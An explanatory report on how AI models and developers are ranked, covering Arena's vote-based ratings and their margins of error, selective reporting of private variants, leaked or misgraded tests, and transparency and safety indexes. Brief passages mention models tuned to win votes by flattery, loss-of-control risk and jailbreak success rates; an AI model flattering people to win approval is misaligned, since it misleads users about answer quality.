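A computer finds the ratings by searching for the set that makes the recorded votes most probable. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* adds that the calculation gives some votes more weight than others, so that showing some models more often than others doesn't bias the scores.

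Votes on fresh prompts are closer to everyday use than an exam is, and developers can't prepare for the specific questions in advance. But voters can judge whether an answer is clear or friendly more easily than whether a long calculation is right, so they may prefer a confident wrong answer to a dull correct one. A high Arena rating is good evidence that people like a model's answers, but weaker evidence that the answers are accurate.

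### Margins of error and ties

Each of these scores is an estimate, and its standard error measures how far it typically falls from the true value by chance. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side. Arena requires at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model. If a model with 1,000 votes had faced evenly matched opponents whose ratings were already known, its standard error would be about 11 Elo points and its interval about ±22.

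A ranker comparing two models needs the margin of error on the difference between their scores, which is larger than the margin on either score. If both models have 1,000 votes and their errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is 11 × √2, or nearly 16 points. A 50-point lead would then be fairly secure, but a lead of less than about 30 points could be luck. Four times as many votes would halve these margins.

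A model's score on a fixed test depends partly on chance, both in which tasks the designers chose and in how the model performs on each run. Artificial Analysis runs the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0 three times, which reduces only the variation between runs. At Astra's score of 59.1%, the margin of error is about ±7 points if all 198 attempts are independent, and about ±12 if a model always succeeds or always fails on a given task. The true margin should lie between the two. The test makes up 10% of the index, so it alone adds about one point of uncertainty to the index in either direction, at least for a reader who cares about command-line work in general rather than these 66 tasks.

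Results from separate runs of Terminal-Bench 4.0 also differ. Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 7.1 points in Artificial Analysis's results, but by only 2.1 in OpenAI's own table. OpenAI had no reason to understate its model's lead, so the difference probably comes from settings and chance.

Margins like these make many of the top models hard to rank. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in July that the three leading models, from three developers, were within three points of one another. Ho and colleagues found that the ten most capable models in their data were within about 0.2 units. The best available models were improving by 0.55 units a year, so 0.2 units is four to five months of progress. Models with the same rounded score may also differ, since 52.6 and 53.4 would both appear as 53. For most purposes, readers are better off treating the leading models as a group and then looking at the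 individual tests that matter to them.

### Choosing the best of many versions

A developer that can submit many versions of a model and publish only the highest score benefits from chance errors. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Arena had allowed this. The study examined data on 2 million comparisons, 243 models and 42 developers from January 2024 to April 2025, and identified 27 private Meta models on Arena in one month before the release of Llama 4. Google, OpenAI and Amazon had also tested privately on a large scale, but many smaller developers did not know that they could.

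Suppose that 27 variants are equally good, and each measured score equals the true rating plus a random error. The developer keeps only the highest score. If the errors follow a normal distribution, that score will on average be about two standard errors above the true rating. With 1,000 votes per variant, this is about 22 Elo points.

| Equally good variants tested | Expected excess of the best score, in standard errors | In Elo points, at 1,000 votes each |
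|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.0 | 22 |

A 22-point lead raises the chance of winning a comparison only from 50% to 53%, but it could move a model up several places where ratings are close. The example doesn't show how much Meta gained, because its variants surely differed in quality and Meta may not have chosen by score alone. Singh and colleagues also tested the effect by submitting private variants to Arena itself, and concluded that choosing among them raises scores.

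*Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, which Arena published under its earlier name, LMArena, argues that this bias disappears quickly as new votes come in. The argument is sound for bias that comes from luck alone. If a model's score is 22 points too high after 1,000 votes and the model then receives 3,000 new ones, the expected excess falls to about 5.5 points, or to zero if Arena discards the first 1,000 votes. However, news outlets may already have reported the inflated score by then.

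Fresh votes don't remove the effect of tailoring a model to Arena's voters. If voters prefer one of 27 variants because it is more flattering or has more attractive formatting, it will keep winning. According to The Decoder, Arena's operators consider this a benefit, since developers are learning to satisfy the preferences of millions of people. Singh and colleagues think it rewards fitting the leaderboard over general quality. Arena's defence is reasonable if the ranking measures popularity, but news reports and investors often use it as a measure of overall capability.

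Meta's Llama 4 Maverick model reached second place on Arena in April 2025, but users who tried the public model found it disappointing, according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. Arena had tested a different version from the one Meta released. In a statement reproduced by the blogger Simon Willison (2025), Arena said that this version was customised to optimise for human preference and that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and added the public version.

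### Access to votes, and Arena's rules now

Developers also learn from the prompts and votes that their models receive. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received 29.7%. Companies with closed models had more variants in testing, and Arena showed their models more often. Up to 34% of a day's comparisons included a model from OpenAI or Google, about ten times the highest rate for the non-profit Allen AI.

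To measure how much this access could help, Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of data and tested it on ArenaHard, a set of prompts drawn from Arena. The model won 23.5% of its comparisons when trained without Arena data and 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the mixture. Training on Arena data therefore helps a great deal on Arena-like prompts, but the experiment can't establish how much of any company's rating came from such training. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, a developer with its own models on Arena, and they disclosed this. That conflict of interest is a reason to check the analysis, though much of it uses public data.

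"The Leaderboard Illusion" also raised a problem with models that Arena had retired. Of the 243 public models, 205 had stopped appearing in comparisons, but Arena's official list of retired models contained only 47. Open models made up 64% of the unannounced removals. Bradley–Terry assumes that each competitor's strength is stable and that enough matchups connect all the competitors. A model that left a year ago was rated on last year's prompts, so its old rating may be misleading if users now ask harder questions.

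Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every private score permanently and to limit how many private variants a developer can test, for example to three at a time. Arena has adopted neither proposal. Its current rules let a developer test several unreleased variants under anonymous labels, receive the results privately, and withdraw a variant before the test is complete. The rules mention the limits of Arena's system but don't give a number. A developer that submits more variants gets more chances at a lucky score. It also gets more training data, because Arena gives developers conversation data from these tests.

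Other rules have become stricter. Arena now marks a score from private testing as preliminary until the model has received enough votes after its release, but it doesn't specify how many. A developer whose model appears on the leaderboard before its public release must confirm in writing that the two versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they turn out to differ. Once the test of a public model begins, the developer can't stop it or hide the score. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models, as Singh and colleagues had requested.

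The April version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), allowed Arena to show new and leading models more often. The current version omits that example and describes models' chances of being shown as typically equal, but Arena can still adjust them to protect the leaderboard or improve the user experience.

### Tests that are too easy, leaked or badly marked

A different weakness of fixed tests is that their questions can leak into training data. OpenAI acknowledged this concern about ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. OpenAI then built a new version using flaws from the previous three months, and the scores fell to 39.0% and 5.5%. Some of the drop may have occurred because the new flaws were harder to exploit, so it doesn't measure contamination directly.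 But it does show that Astra's perfect score didn't mean it could exploit any flaw it was given.

A leaked test affects the ranking methods differently. In a weighted average, if a test counts for 10% and a model's score on it is inflated by 20 points, the model's index rises by two points, which was the gap between first and third place in v4.3. In Epoch's method, if only one model was trained on the questions, its unusually high score stands out against its other results. If every recent model was trained on them, the method may underestimate the test's difficulty, and the error is much harder to notice.

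Artificial Analysis has responded by keeping more of its questions or answers private. Private material made up 20% of the index's weight in v4.1, 40% in v4.2 and 45% in v4.3. It has also dropped tests that have become too easy. In v4.2 it removed GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions on which six leading models in OpenAI's table were all scoring between 92.6% and 96.0%.

Some tests have had grading errors. Until September 2026, Artificial Analysis gave code in SciCode, a test of scientific programming, only 60 seconds to run, so correct but slow programs failed. It then raised the limit to 300 seconds and marked the answers again. It also corrected mistakes in the answer key of AA-LCR, a test on long documents. In November, it re-marked every model on CritPt after the test's creators improved the grading. Outsiders would find it harder to catch such mistakes in a private test.

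## How is a developer's openness scored?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index counts what a developer discloses, because testing a model can't show outsiders where its training data came from. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model on which people build other products. The index scores each company on its flagship model and some of its business practices.

The third edition came out in December 2025. It was still current in October 2026, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). It covers models from the first half of 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which both companies have since replaced.

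### One hundred yes-or-no questions

Each of the 100 indicators is worth one point, and a company gets either the whole point or nothing. The indicators fall into three domains.

| Domain | Indicators | Subjects | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upstream | 34 | Data, labour, computing power, energy and money used to make the model | What did the model cost to build? |
| Model | 30 | Design, capabilities, risks, safeguards and release | How far does the training data overlap with the tests? |
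| Downstream | 36 | Users, rules for use, and monitoring after release | Which five businesses use the model most? |

Every indicator comes with a definition, notes on what would satisfy it, and an example of a good answer. Wan and colleagues kept only nine indicators unchanged for 2025 and wrote 55 new ones. Under the old rules, a company could earn a point for a vague statement, such as that its language model was capable of "text generation". It must now list the capabilities it specifically aimed for in post-training, the stage after a model's initial training.

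Other rules became easier to satisfy. Companies now need to name only their five largest data sources of each kind. A company can also earn a point for a fact it doesn't know, as long as it says so and names whoever does. For example, a developer that rents its computers may depend on the cloud provider for energy figures. The team also generally awards the point if a contract forbids disclosure and the company says so.

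### Two answers about hardware

One upstream indicator concerns the main hardware used to build the model: "is the amount and type of hardware disclosed?" AI21 Labs wrote that it trained its Jamba model on about 1,500 processors, split roughly 60:40 between Nvidia and Google, and it named the chip types. In 2024 it had given an exact number for each type. The new answer is vaguer, but it still covers both amount and type, so AI21 kept the point.

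Meta reported 7.38 million GPU hours on Nvidia H100 chips, where a GPU hour is one chip running for one hour. Meta gave the type of chip but not the number. The total could come from 10,000 chips running for 738 hours, about a month, or from 20,000 chips running for half as long. Meta's answer therefore fell short, although in 2024 it had reported using 16,000 chips for an earlier model.

The result slightly undervalues Meta's disclosure. Someone who knows how fast an H100 is can use Meta's GPU hours to estimate the total computing power that went into the model, but can't do the same with AI21's answer. Only IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, earned the point for a separate indicator that covers total computing power.

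A point can also depend on how much detail a developer discloses. OpenAI and Anthropic both run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. OpenAI earned the point by describing its programme in detail, but Anthropic didn't because it hadn't disclosed key terms.

### From 23 invitations to 13 scores

In April 2025 the team asked 23 companies to report on themselves using the 100 indicators. Seven agreed: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. That was 30%, down from 74% a year earlier, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company said it wasn't an AI developer, another said it was too busy, and a third said this kind of transparency didn't suit companies that sell to businesses. The third reason looks weak, since the three highest scorers all sell mainly to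 businesses.

The team compiled reports for six companies it considered too important to leave out: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. The other ten received no score. If those ten are less open than the scored companies, as their absence perhaps suggests, the published average is too high for the industry as a whole.

Companies that wrote their own reports had four weeks, with up to two more on request. For the other six, team members searched company websites, code repositories, model cards, papers and regulatory filings. A Chinese speaker on the team handled the Chinese documents. The team also built an AI agent on Claude 4, which carried out the same search separately. It could read PDF files it found and run up to ten web searches per indicator on the company's official sites.

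On average, the agent found relevant information that people had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information that people had found on eight. It did best on downstream indicators, where the facts are scattered across many web pages, while people did better on upstream ones, where the answer is often deep inside a long technical report. The agent also returned passages that seemed relevant but didn't answer the question, and it often took an expert to tell the difference. Team members therefore reviewed everything it found, and no AI system determined a published score. The human review also matters because the agent ran on a model from Anthropic, one of the six companies in the search.

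Two team members then independently scored each of the 1,300 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 89.4% and settled the other 138 by discussion. If they had awarded points at random, at roughly the rate the team did at this stage, they would have agreed about 57% of the time. The much higher actual agreement suggests that the criteria are fairly clear, though they still leave some room for judgement.

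Every company saw its draft scores, whether or not it had written a report, and had a week for a first response. Companies corrected, clarified or added to their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators. Their scores rose by 9.71 points on average, almost a quarter of the final average. AI21 Labs gained the most, 19 points, and finished with 66. The exchange helps the team fix its mistakes, but it also favours companies with staff to spare for it.

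### The 2025 scores

The average score was 40.69 out of 100. In the table below, "open" means the developer has released the flagship model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training.

| Company | Score | Author of the report | Weights | Main customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | Company | Open | Businesses |
| Writer | 72 | Company | Closed | Businesses |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Company | Open | Businesses |
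| Anthropic | 46 | Index team | Closed | Both |
| Google | 41 | Company | Closed | Both |
| Amazon | 39 | Company | Closed | Businesses |
| OpenAI | 35 | Company | Closed | Both |
| DeepSeek | 32 | Index team | Open | Both |
| Meta | 31 | Company | Open | Consumers |
| Alibaba | 26 | Index team | Open | Both |
| Mistral | 18 | Index team | Closed | Both |
| Midjourney | 14 | Index team | Closed | Consumers |
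| xAI | 14 | Index team | Closed | Both |

Wan and colleagues divide the companies into three groups. The top three companies averaged 78 and the bottom three averaged 15. The middle seven, which include the largest American developers, averaged 36. IBM has a large effect on the overall average, which would be about 36 without it.

Companies disclosed least about how they made their models. They earned an average of 9.2 of the 34 upstream points, compared with 13.8 of 30 in the model domain and 17.8 of 36 downstream. Eight companies earned none of the five points for basic properties of the training data, such as its size and the languages in it. Only IBM named the sources of the data it licensed, although the press has reported many such deals. Ten companies gave no figures for the energy, carbon emissions or water involved in training. Only IBM and Writer disclosed what their models cost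 to make, about $10 million for IBM and $7–8 million for Writer.

Twelve of the 13 companies published results from capability tests, but none adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with those tests. Usually only the developer can check this, because outsiders rarely have the training data. Only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to re-run their capability tests, and only IBM did so for risk tests.

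Companies disclosed more where they had ordinary business or legal reasons to. All 13 published their terms of use, a log of changes to the model, and the uses they permit and prohibit. Wan and colleagues point out that terms of use can help a developer defend itself in court, and that customers need change logs to keep their products working.

### Business customers and open weights

The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68. The seven that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30, and the two that serve mainly consumers averaged 22.5. Wan and colleagues suggest that a business that builds a product on a model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has more reason to ask about data, testing and safeguards.

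All four business-focused companies also wrote their own reports, which tends to raise a score. But Google, Meta and OpenAI wrote theirs too and averaged only 36, so this can't be the whole explanation. Having business customers doesn't guarantee openness either, since Amazon scored slightly lower than Google.

The rule about unknown facts may account for some of the gap. IBM and Writer said they lacked key information about how their customers used their models, yet Writer earned all five points for usage data and IBM earned four. No company in the index published detailed figures on the amount of use. The two companies presumably earned some of these points by explaining what they didn't know. The rule is fair, because a company can't publish figures it doesn't have, but an explanation gives readers less information than a figure would.

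Developers of open models averaged 50 and developers of closed models 35. This is weak evidence that developers who release their weights also disclose more about other things, because most of the gap comes from IBM. The other four open developers averaged 39. The median open developer, DeepSeek, scored 32, while the median for closed developers was 37. Four members of the index team warn against assuming that a developer that releases its weights will be open about other things, in Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). Releasing weights lets anyone run and modify a model, but it doesn't disclose the model's data sources or energy use.

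### What the score rewards

Developers earn points for disclosing information, whether or not it reflects well on them. IBM earned its point for risk evaluation by publishing scores for seven kinds of harm. The scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.87, where higher is better, but much worse scores would have earned the same point. The scorers judge whether a disclosure is specific enough, and the method has no separate step for testing whether it is true.

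Because all the indicators count equally, the total can mislead someone who cares mainly about one subject. Ten indicators in the model domain concern risks and safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic each earned seven of these points and Writer earned four, although Writer finished 37 points ahead of OpenAI overall. Those ten indicators are more useful than the total for readers who are mainly worried about dangerous capabilities.

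The scores also vary with who wrote the report. The seven companies that wrote their own averaged 54, and the six that left it to the team averaged 25. Wan and colleagues offer two explanations. A company can reveal facts that no outsider could find, such as how it organises the staff who build its models. Alternatively, companies that decline to write a report may be more secretive.

To separate these explanations, they looked at six indicators that a company can satisfy only with something already public, such as downloadable weights or terms of use. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 of these six points and the others averaged 3.5, so the first group does seem more open in general. But the second group scored about three-quarters as much as the first on these indicators and less than half as much on the full index, so writing the report probably helps as well, though six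 indicators are too few to show how much. The disadvantage isn't decisive, since Anthropic didn't write its own report but still outscored Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta, although it discussed its draft scores with the team at length.

IBM copied the format of the team's example answers for almost every indicator. This makes its answers easy to compare with other companies', but some of its lead may reflect how carefully it completed the form. Wan and colleagues accept that effort considerably influences the scores. They also acknowledge that their team, based entirely in the United States, may have missed disclosures by foreign companies or framed some questions in an American way.

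### The case for measuring it anyway

IBM earned all 34 upstream points, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. Wan and colleagues argue that if one company can disclose all of this information, others withhold it largely by choice.

Google told the team that details of its training data could help attackers poison that data, and that figures on computing power, combined with other facts, could reveal its methods to competitors. The worry about competitors is plausible, because the companies whose models probably used the most computing power tend to disclose the least about it. IBM's score shows that full disclosure is possible, but IBM spent about $10 million on its model, and Google might have much more to lose from disclosure.

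Security is less convincing as a general reason for withholding information. Eight companies earned the point for describing how they prevent theft of their models' weights. They included Google and Anthropic, although both had cited security as a reason for not disclosing information on other indicators.

The team's requests can also lead companies to disclose new information. An earlier study of 16 companies that had made voluntary security commitments to the White House found that 11 had published nothing about how they protect model weights by the end of 2024. Wan and colleagues say that some companies disclosed their protections for the first time because of the index.

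Rishi Bommasani, one of the index's creators, hoped when it launched in 2023 that the comparison would motivate companies to disclose more, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*. He and his colleagues also wanted to help governments decide what to regulate. On many of the subjects companies disclose least about, Wan and colleagues don't expect market pressure to improve disclosure.

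## How are safety practices and safety promises graded?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives a company the same credit for disclosing a weak safeguard as for disclosing a strong one. To grade safety itself, evaluators must decide what a developer should do and how far short it falls. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index uses a panel of experts to judge each company as a whole. SaferAI's researchers instead grade only each company's safety framework, using a fixed checklist.

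### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute published the fourth edition of its index in July 2026. It chose companies by their rank on Arena's leaderboard in April, their continued investment in leading models, and their location. It wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. Mistral was included for the first time. DeepSeek stayed in the index, although it had no model near the top of the leaderboard when the institute chose the companies.

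The 37 indicators fall into six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | Example of a question | Best grade | Worst grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Did outsiders test the model before its release? | C+ | F |
| Current harms | 9 | How did the company respond to serious incidents? | B- | F |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Has the company set measurable limits on risk? | B- | F |
| Existential safety | 4 | Does it have a credible plan for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities? | D+ | F |
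| Governance and accountability | 4 | Can employees report safety concerns without fear? | B | F |
| Information sharing | 10 | Does it publish the standing instructions it gives its models? | B+ | D- |

The institute's staff gather system cards, research papers, company policies, news reports and the results of outside safety benchmarks, and sort them by company and indicator into grading sheets for the reviewers. The sheets also cover Chinese regulation, because a Chinese developer may be following a legal rule where an American one would publish a voluntary policy. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no published safety framework but got a D- in that domain rather than an F, partly because they have dedicated safety teams.

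Some information isn't public, so in April the institute also sent each company a survey of 35 questions. Many are about whistleblowing, and others are about how companies use new models internally before release. The 2026 version includes questions about each outside tester's financial and other ties to the company. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, although xAI had answered before.

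Seven experts then graded the evidence. They included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Yi Zeng, an AI professor at Renmin University of China. Each reviewer gave every company a letter grade in only the domains that suited their expertise. The institute converted the letters to numbers on an American university scale, where A is 4.0, B is 3.0, C is 2.0, D is 1.0 and F is 0, with pluses and minuses in between. It averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domains to get the overall score.

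Because the domains count equally, an indicator tends to matter more in a domain with fewer indicators. If a reviewer gives every indicator in a domain the same weight, each of the four on existential safety makes up about 4.2% of the overall score, while each of the ten on information sharing makes up about 1.7%. But reviewers can give more weight to whatever they consider most important.

Suppose a company deserves an A for its benchmark results and a D for its handling of incidents. A reviewer who gives the benchmarks three-quarters of the weight would grade it 3.25, nearly a B+, while one who gives them one-quarter would grade it 1.75, about a C-. Both weightings are defensible, and the two grades average 2.5. The institute publishes only such averages and keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the reviewers agreed.

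Letting reviewers decide how much each indicator counts can lead to uneven treatment. The institute added an indicator on military use in 2026 and reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all reversed earlier bans on military applications. But it said the reviewers explicitly weighed military work only for Anthropic. Anthropic still received the best grade for current harms. Fixed weights would have forced the reviewers to count military use for every company, but also to count indicators they thought trivial or badly designed.

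Expert reviewers can respond to facts that a checklist wouldn't anticipate. xAI received an F in the current harms domain after reviewers cited reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexual images of children. In risk assessment, they noted that none of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model under review. Such a trial measures whether people can carry out a harmful task better with the model's help than without it. They also criticised OpenAI because outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside tests related to internal use, so the others may have done no better.

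### Who answered the survey, and who came where

The last column of this table shows what each company's grade would be if the institute rounded the score to the nearest letter.

| Company | Answered the survey | Score | Published grade | Nearest grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | Yes | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
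| Z.ai | Yes | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | 0.87 | D- | D |
| xAI | No | 0.65 | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | No | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | No | 0.33 | F | F |

The five companies that answered took the first five places. The same happened in the previous edition, according to the Future of Life Institute. Between December 2025 and July 2026, xAI fell from fourth to seventh after answering only the first time, while Meta, which answered only the second time, rose from sixth to fourth.

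Answering the survey is one of the ten indicators on information sharing, but that can't explain much of the pattern. With equal weights, moving from an F to an A on one of those indicators adds only about 0.07 points to the overall score. The answers may matter more as evidence. Meta and Google DeepMind, for example, used the survey to describe whistleblowing policies that they hadn't published. Companies with more to show are also probably more willing to answer. Meta had published a more detailed safety framework by July, and xAI had a poor record of incidents, so their swap doesn't establish how the survey affected either company.

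Mistral's last place led to a public disagreement. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, the company said the index wasn't suited to the way it develops its open models. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said it had contacted Mistral "many, many times" about the survey. Mistral's objection is fair for some indicators. One covers whether a company prevents customers from removing a model's safeguards through further training, which a developer that gives away its weights can hardly do. But such a developer can still publish a whistleblowing policy or a safety framework.

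A few indicators also measure agreement with a position on AI policy. One is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable. A company could run careful tests and still disagree with the statement.

### Two hundredths of a point

OpenAI scored 2.31 in December 2025 and received a C+. In July 2026 it scored 2.28, which is 0.02 points below the value of a C+ (2.3), and received a C. The published grades in both editions fit a rule that a company gets a grade only if its score reaches that grade's full value.

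Google DeepMind's score fell further over the same period, from 2.08 to 2.01, but its grade remained a C. A reader who saw only the letter grades would conclude that only OpenAI had slipped. The Future of Life Institute's report gives OpenAI two different grades for the same score of 2.28, a C in its table and a C+ in a sentence above the table. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also gives OpenAI a C. The institute's web page for the index describes a scale without pluses or minuses, on which OpenAI would have received a C both times.

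A change of 0.03 is too small to attribute to OpenAI's conduct. Between the editions, two of the eight reviewers left, one joined, and the institute added two indicators. Higher grades from very few reviewers would have restored the C+. For example, if two of the four reviewers grading a domain had each raised OpenAI's grade by one step of 0.3, the domain average would have risen by 0.15 and the overall score by 0.025.

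The rule also affects the index's headline findings. The institute reported that three companies had failed, one each from the United States, China and Europe, and concluded that inadequate safety is a global problem. If it had rounded scores to the nearest letter, only Mistral would have failed and Anthropic would have received a B-. Neither rule is wrong, but the numerical scores are a better guide than the letters. Even the scores can't support fine distinctions, such as the 0.01-point difference between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

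### SaferAI's 65 criteria

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes SaferAI's method and applies it to twelve companies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists the same twelve as having published a framework. Several of them, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Emirati company G42, are not in the AI Safety Index.

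The SaferAI team left out companies that had no framework to score. Six of those, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), had promised to publish one under commitments made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. The median score of the twelve companies that were scored was 18%. Counting the six as zeros would have lowered it to 13.5%.

SaferAI's researchers took their criteria from an earlier proposal that adapts risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power to AI. The criteria cover four dimensions, which count equally:

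- **Risk identification:** how the company works out what could go wrong.
- **Risk analysis and evaluation:** how much risk it will accept, and what measurements would show that a model is approaching that limit.
- **Risk treatment:** which safeguards it will use, and how it will check that they work.
- **Risk governance:** who makes the decisions, and who can challenge them.

For each criterion, a company gets 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A score of 0% means the framework doesn't mention the subject, 50% means it covers the subject reasonably well but with important gaps, and 100% means it meets the highest possible standard. A company gets less credit for writing that it "may" do something than for writing that it will. Each criterion's weight reflects how important the team considers it and is the same for every company.

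One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then checked all the scores for consistency. Scoring twelve companies on 65 criteria produced 780 scores. The team published the reasons for each one, with quotations from the framework and suggestions for improvement, in more than 100,000 words. Readers who think a score is unfair can find the passage behind it and make their case, which they can't do with a reviewer's confidential grade.

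*Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* describes SaferAI's earlier rating system, which gave grades out of five. The organisation's first ratings, in 2024, also took account of system cards and research papers. Stelling and colleagues dropped those documents because large companies publish more of them and because a card may describe something a company did only once. In 2022, for example, Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to look for unexpected weaknesses. If its current framework doesn't mention the practice, a reader can't tell whether the company still does it. The narrower scope makes the comparison fairer, but a company may now get no credit for good work it does without having promised to.

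### From a sentence in a framework to a score

One criterion is whether a company has stated its risk tolerance, the maximum risk it is willing to accept. The company must state it explicitly for every area of risk, but can describe it in words instead of giving a number. Stelling and colleagues scored three of the frameworks as follows.

- **Meta: 75%.** Meta lists "catastrophic outcomes we must strive to prevent" in each area of risk that it covers. One of them is widespread economic damage from fraud and scams on a large scale.
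- **xAI: 50%.** For misuse, xAI draws the line at 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage, whether the cause is a cyberterrorist attack on vital infrastructure or a weapon of mass destruction. It sets no tolerance for loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and people can't stop it.
- **Google DeepMind: 10%.** The company refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" but doesn't define either part of the phrase. It also says that its thresholds for misaligned models are exploratory and have no explicit limit on acceptable risk attached to them.

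xAI scores lower than Meta on this criterion, despite giving a more precise figure, because the criterion is about covering every area of risk and xAI leaves out an important one. Under a separate criterion, companies are expected to combine severity with probability, for example by accepting no more than a one-in-10,000 chance per year of an accident that kills a thousand people. No company scored above 10% on it. OpenAI scored 10% for defining severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it doesn't say how likely such harm would have to be to become unacceptable.

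Companies also scored almost zero for explaining how they chose their risk tolerances. Combining all the criteria on risk tolerance lowered Meta's score from 75% to 22%, which was still the highest of the twelve companies.

Another rater might reasonably have given Meta 50% or xAI 75% on the first criterion. If that criterion had an average weight, one sixty-fifth of the total, such a change would move a company's overall score by about 0.4 points. Anthropic finished one point ahead of OpenAI, so three changes of this size could reverse their order, but they could not drop either company to third place, which was nine points below OpenAI.

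### The scores and the peer ceiling

The table gives the top five companies' scores in per cent. The other seven scored between 18% and 8%.

| Dimension | Anthropic | OpenAI | G42 | Meta | Google DeepMind | Median of all twelve | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | 26 | 32 | 17 | 23 | 22 | 16 | 47 |
| Analysis and evaluation | 21 | 28 | 18 | 27 | 21 | 17 | 39 |
| Treatment | 41 | 38 | 24 | 20 | 27 | 21 | 54 |
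| Governance | 49 | 35 | 38 | 15 | 12 | 20 | 75 |
| Overall | 34 | 33 | 24 | 21 | 20 | 18 | 54 |

SaferAI measures AI companies against industries that have managed serious hazards for decades, and Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational. A score of 34% is therefore not necessarily worse than the C+ that Anthropic received from the Future of Life Institute.

The peer ceiling is the score a company would get if it adopted the best practice found at any rival on every criterion. To calculate it, the SaferAI team takes the highest score that any of the twelve companies achieved on each criterion and applies the usual weights:

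peer ceiling = *w*₁*m*₁ + *w*₂*m*₂ + … + *w*₆₅*m*₆₅

Here *m* is the highest score on a criterion and *w* is that criterion's share of the total. Suppose there were two equally weighted criteria. Company A scores 75% and 10%, an average of 42.5%, and company B scores 25% and 50%, an average of 37.5%. The ceiling is the average of A's 75% and B's 50%, or 62.5%, which is well above either company's average.

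The calculation has to be done criterion by criterion because good practices are scattered across companies. A company that copied the best overall performer in each of the four dimensions would score only 37.5%, because it would also copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's weak points. To reach 54%, it would have to borrow from companies with much lower overall scores. Amazon scored 18% overall but 74% for its measures against theft of its models, which it describes over nearly three pages. Cohere came last with 8% but scored 75% on one criterion because it explains clearly how it decides which risks are most severe and probable.

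Stelling and colleagues argue that the ceiling undermines the excuse that stronger commitments are impractical, since some company has already made each one. The argument is most persuasive for governance, where the ceiling is 75% and the median only 20%. For example, Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive in charge of risk, which requires no scientific breakthrough, while the median company scored zero.

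The argument is weaker for commitments that require some companies to give up more than others. Cohere gives up little by promising to restrict models with capabilities it may never reach, whereas the same promise could keep OpenAI from releasing a major product. Scoring errors also tend to raise the ceiling. If the researchers scored one company too generously on a criterion, that score may become the maximum, but if they scored it too harshly, another company's score usually takes its place. Adding companies can raise the ceiling but can't lower it unless existing scores change.

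A company that copied the best available practice on every subject would still have serious gaps, because on some subjects no company does well. None of the twelve companies scored above 10% for a process to discover entirely new kinds of risk, or for measurable standards for its safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's restrictions). All twelve scored zero on a commitment not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

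### What neither body can see

xAI illustrates how far a written framework can differ from a company's behaviour. Stelling and colleagues found that only xAI and Meta described concrete ways in which their models might contribute to a catastrophe, and they considered xAI's five-step account of how someone might develop a biological or chemical weapon the best in the industry. But xAI had also promised to share its test results, and then released Grok 4 without a system card. SaferAI's method takes the promise at face value. The Future of Life Institute can take account of the broken promise, and its reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

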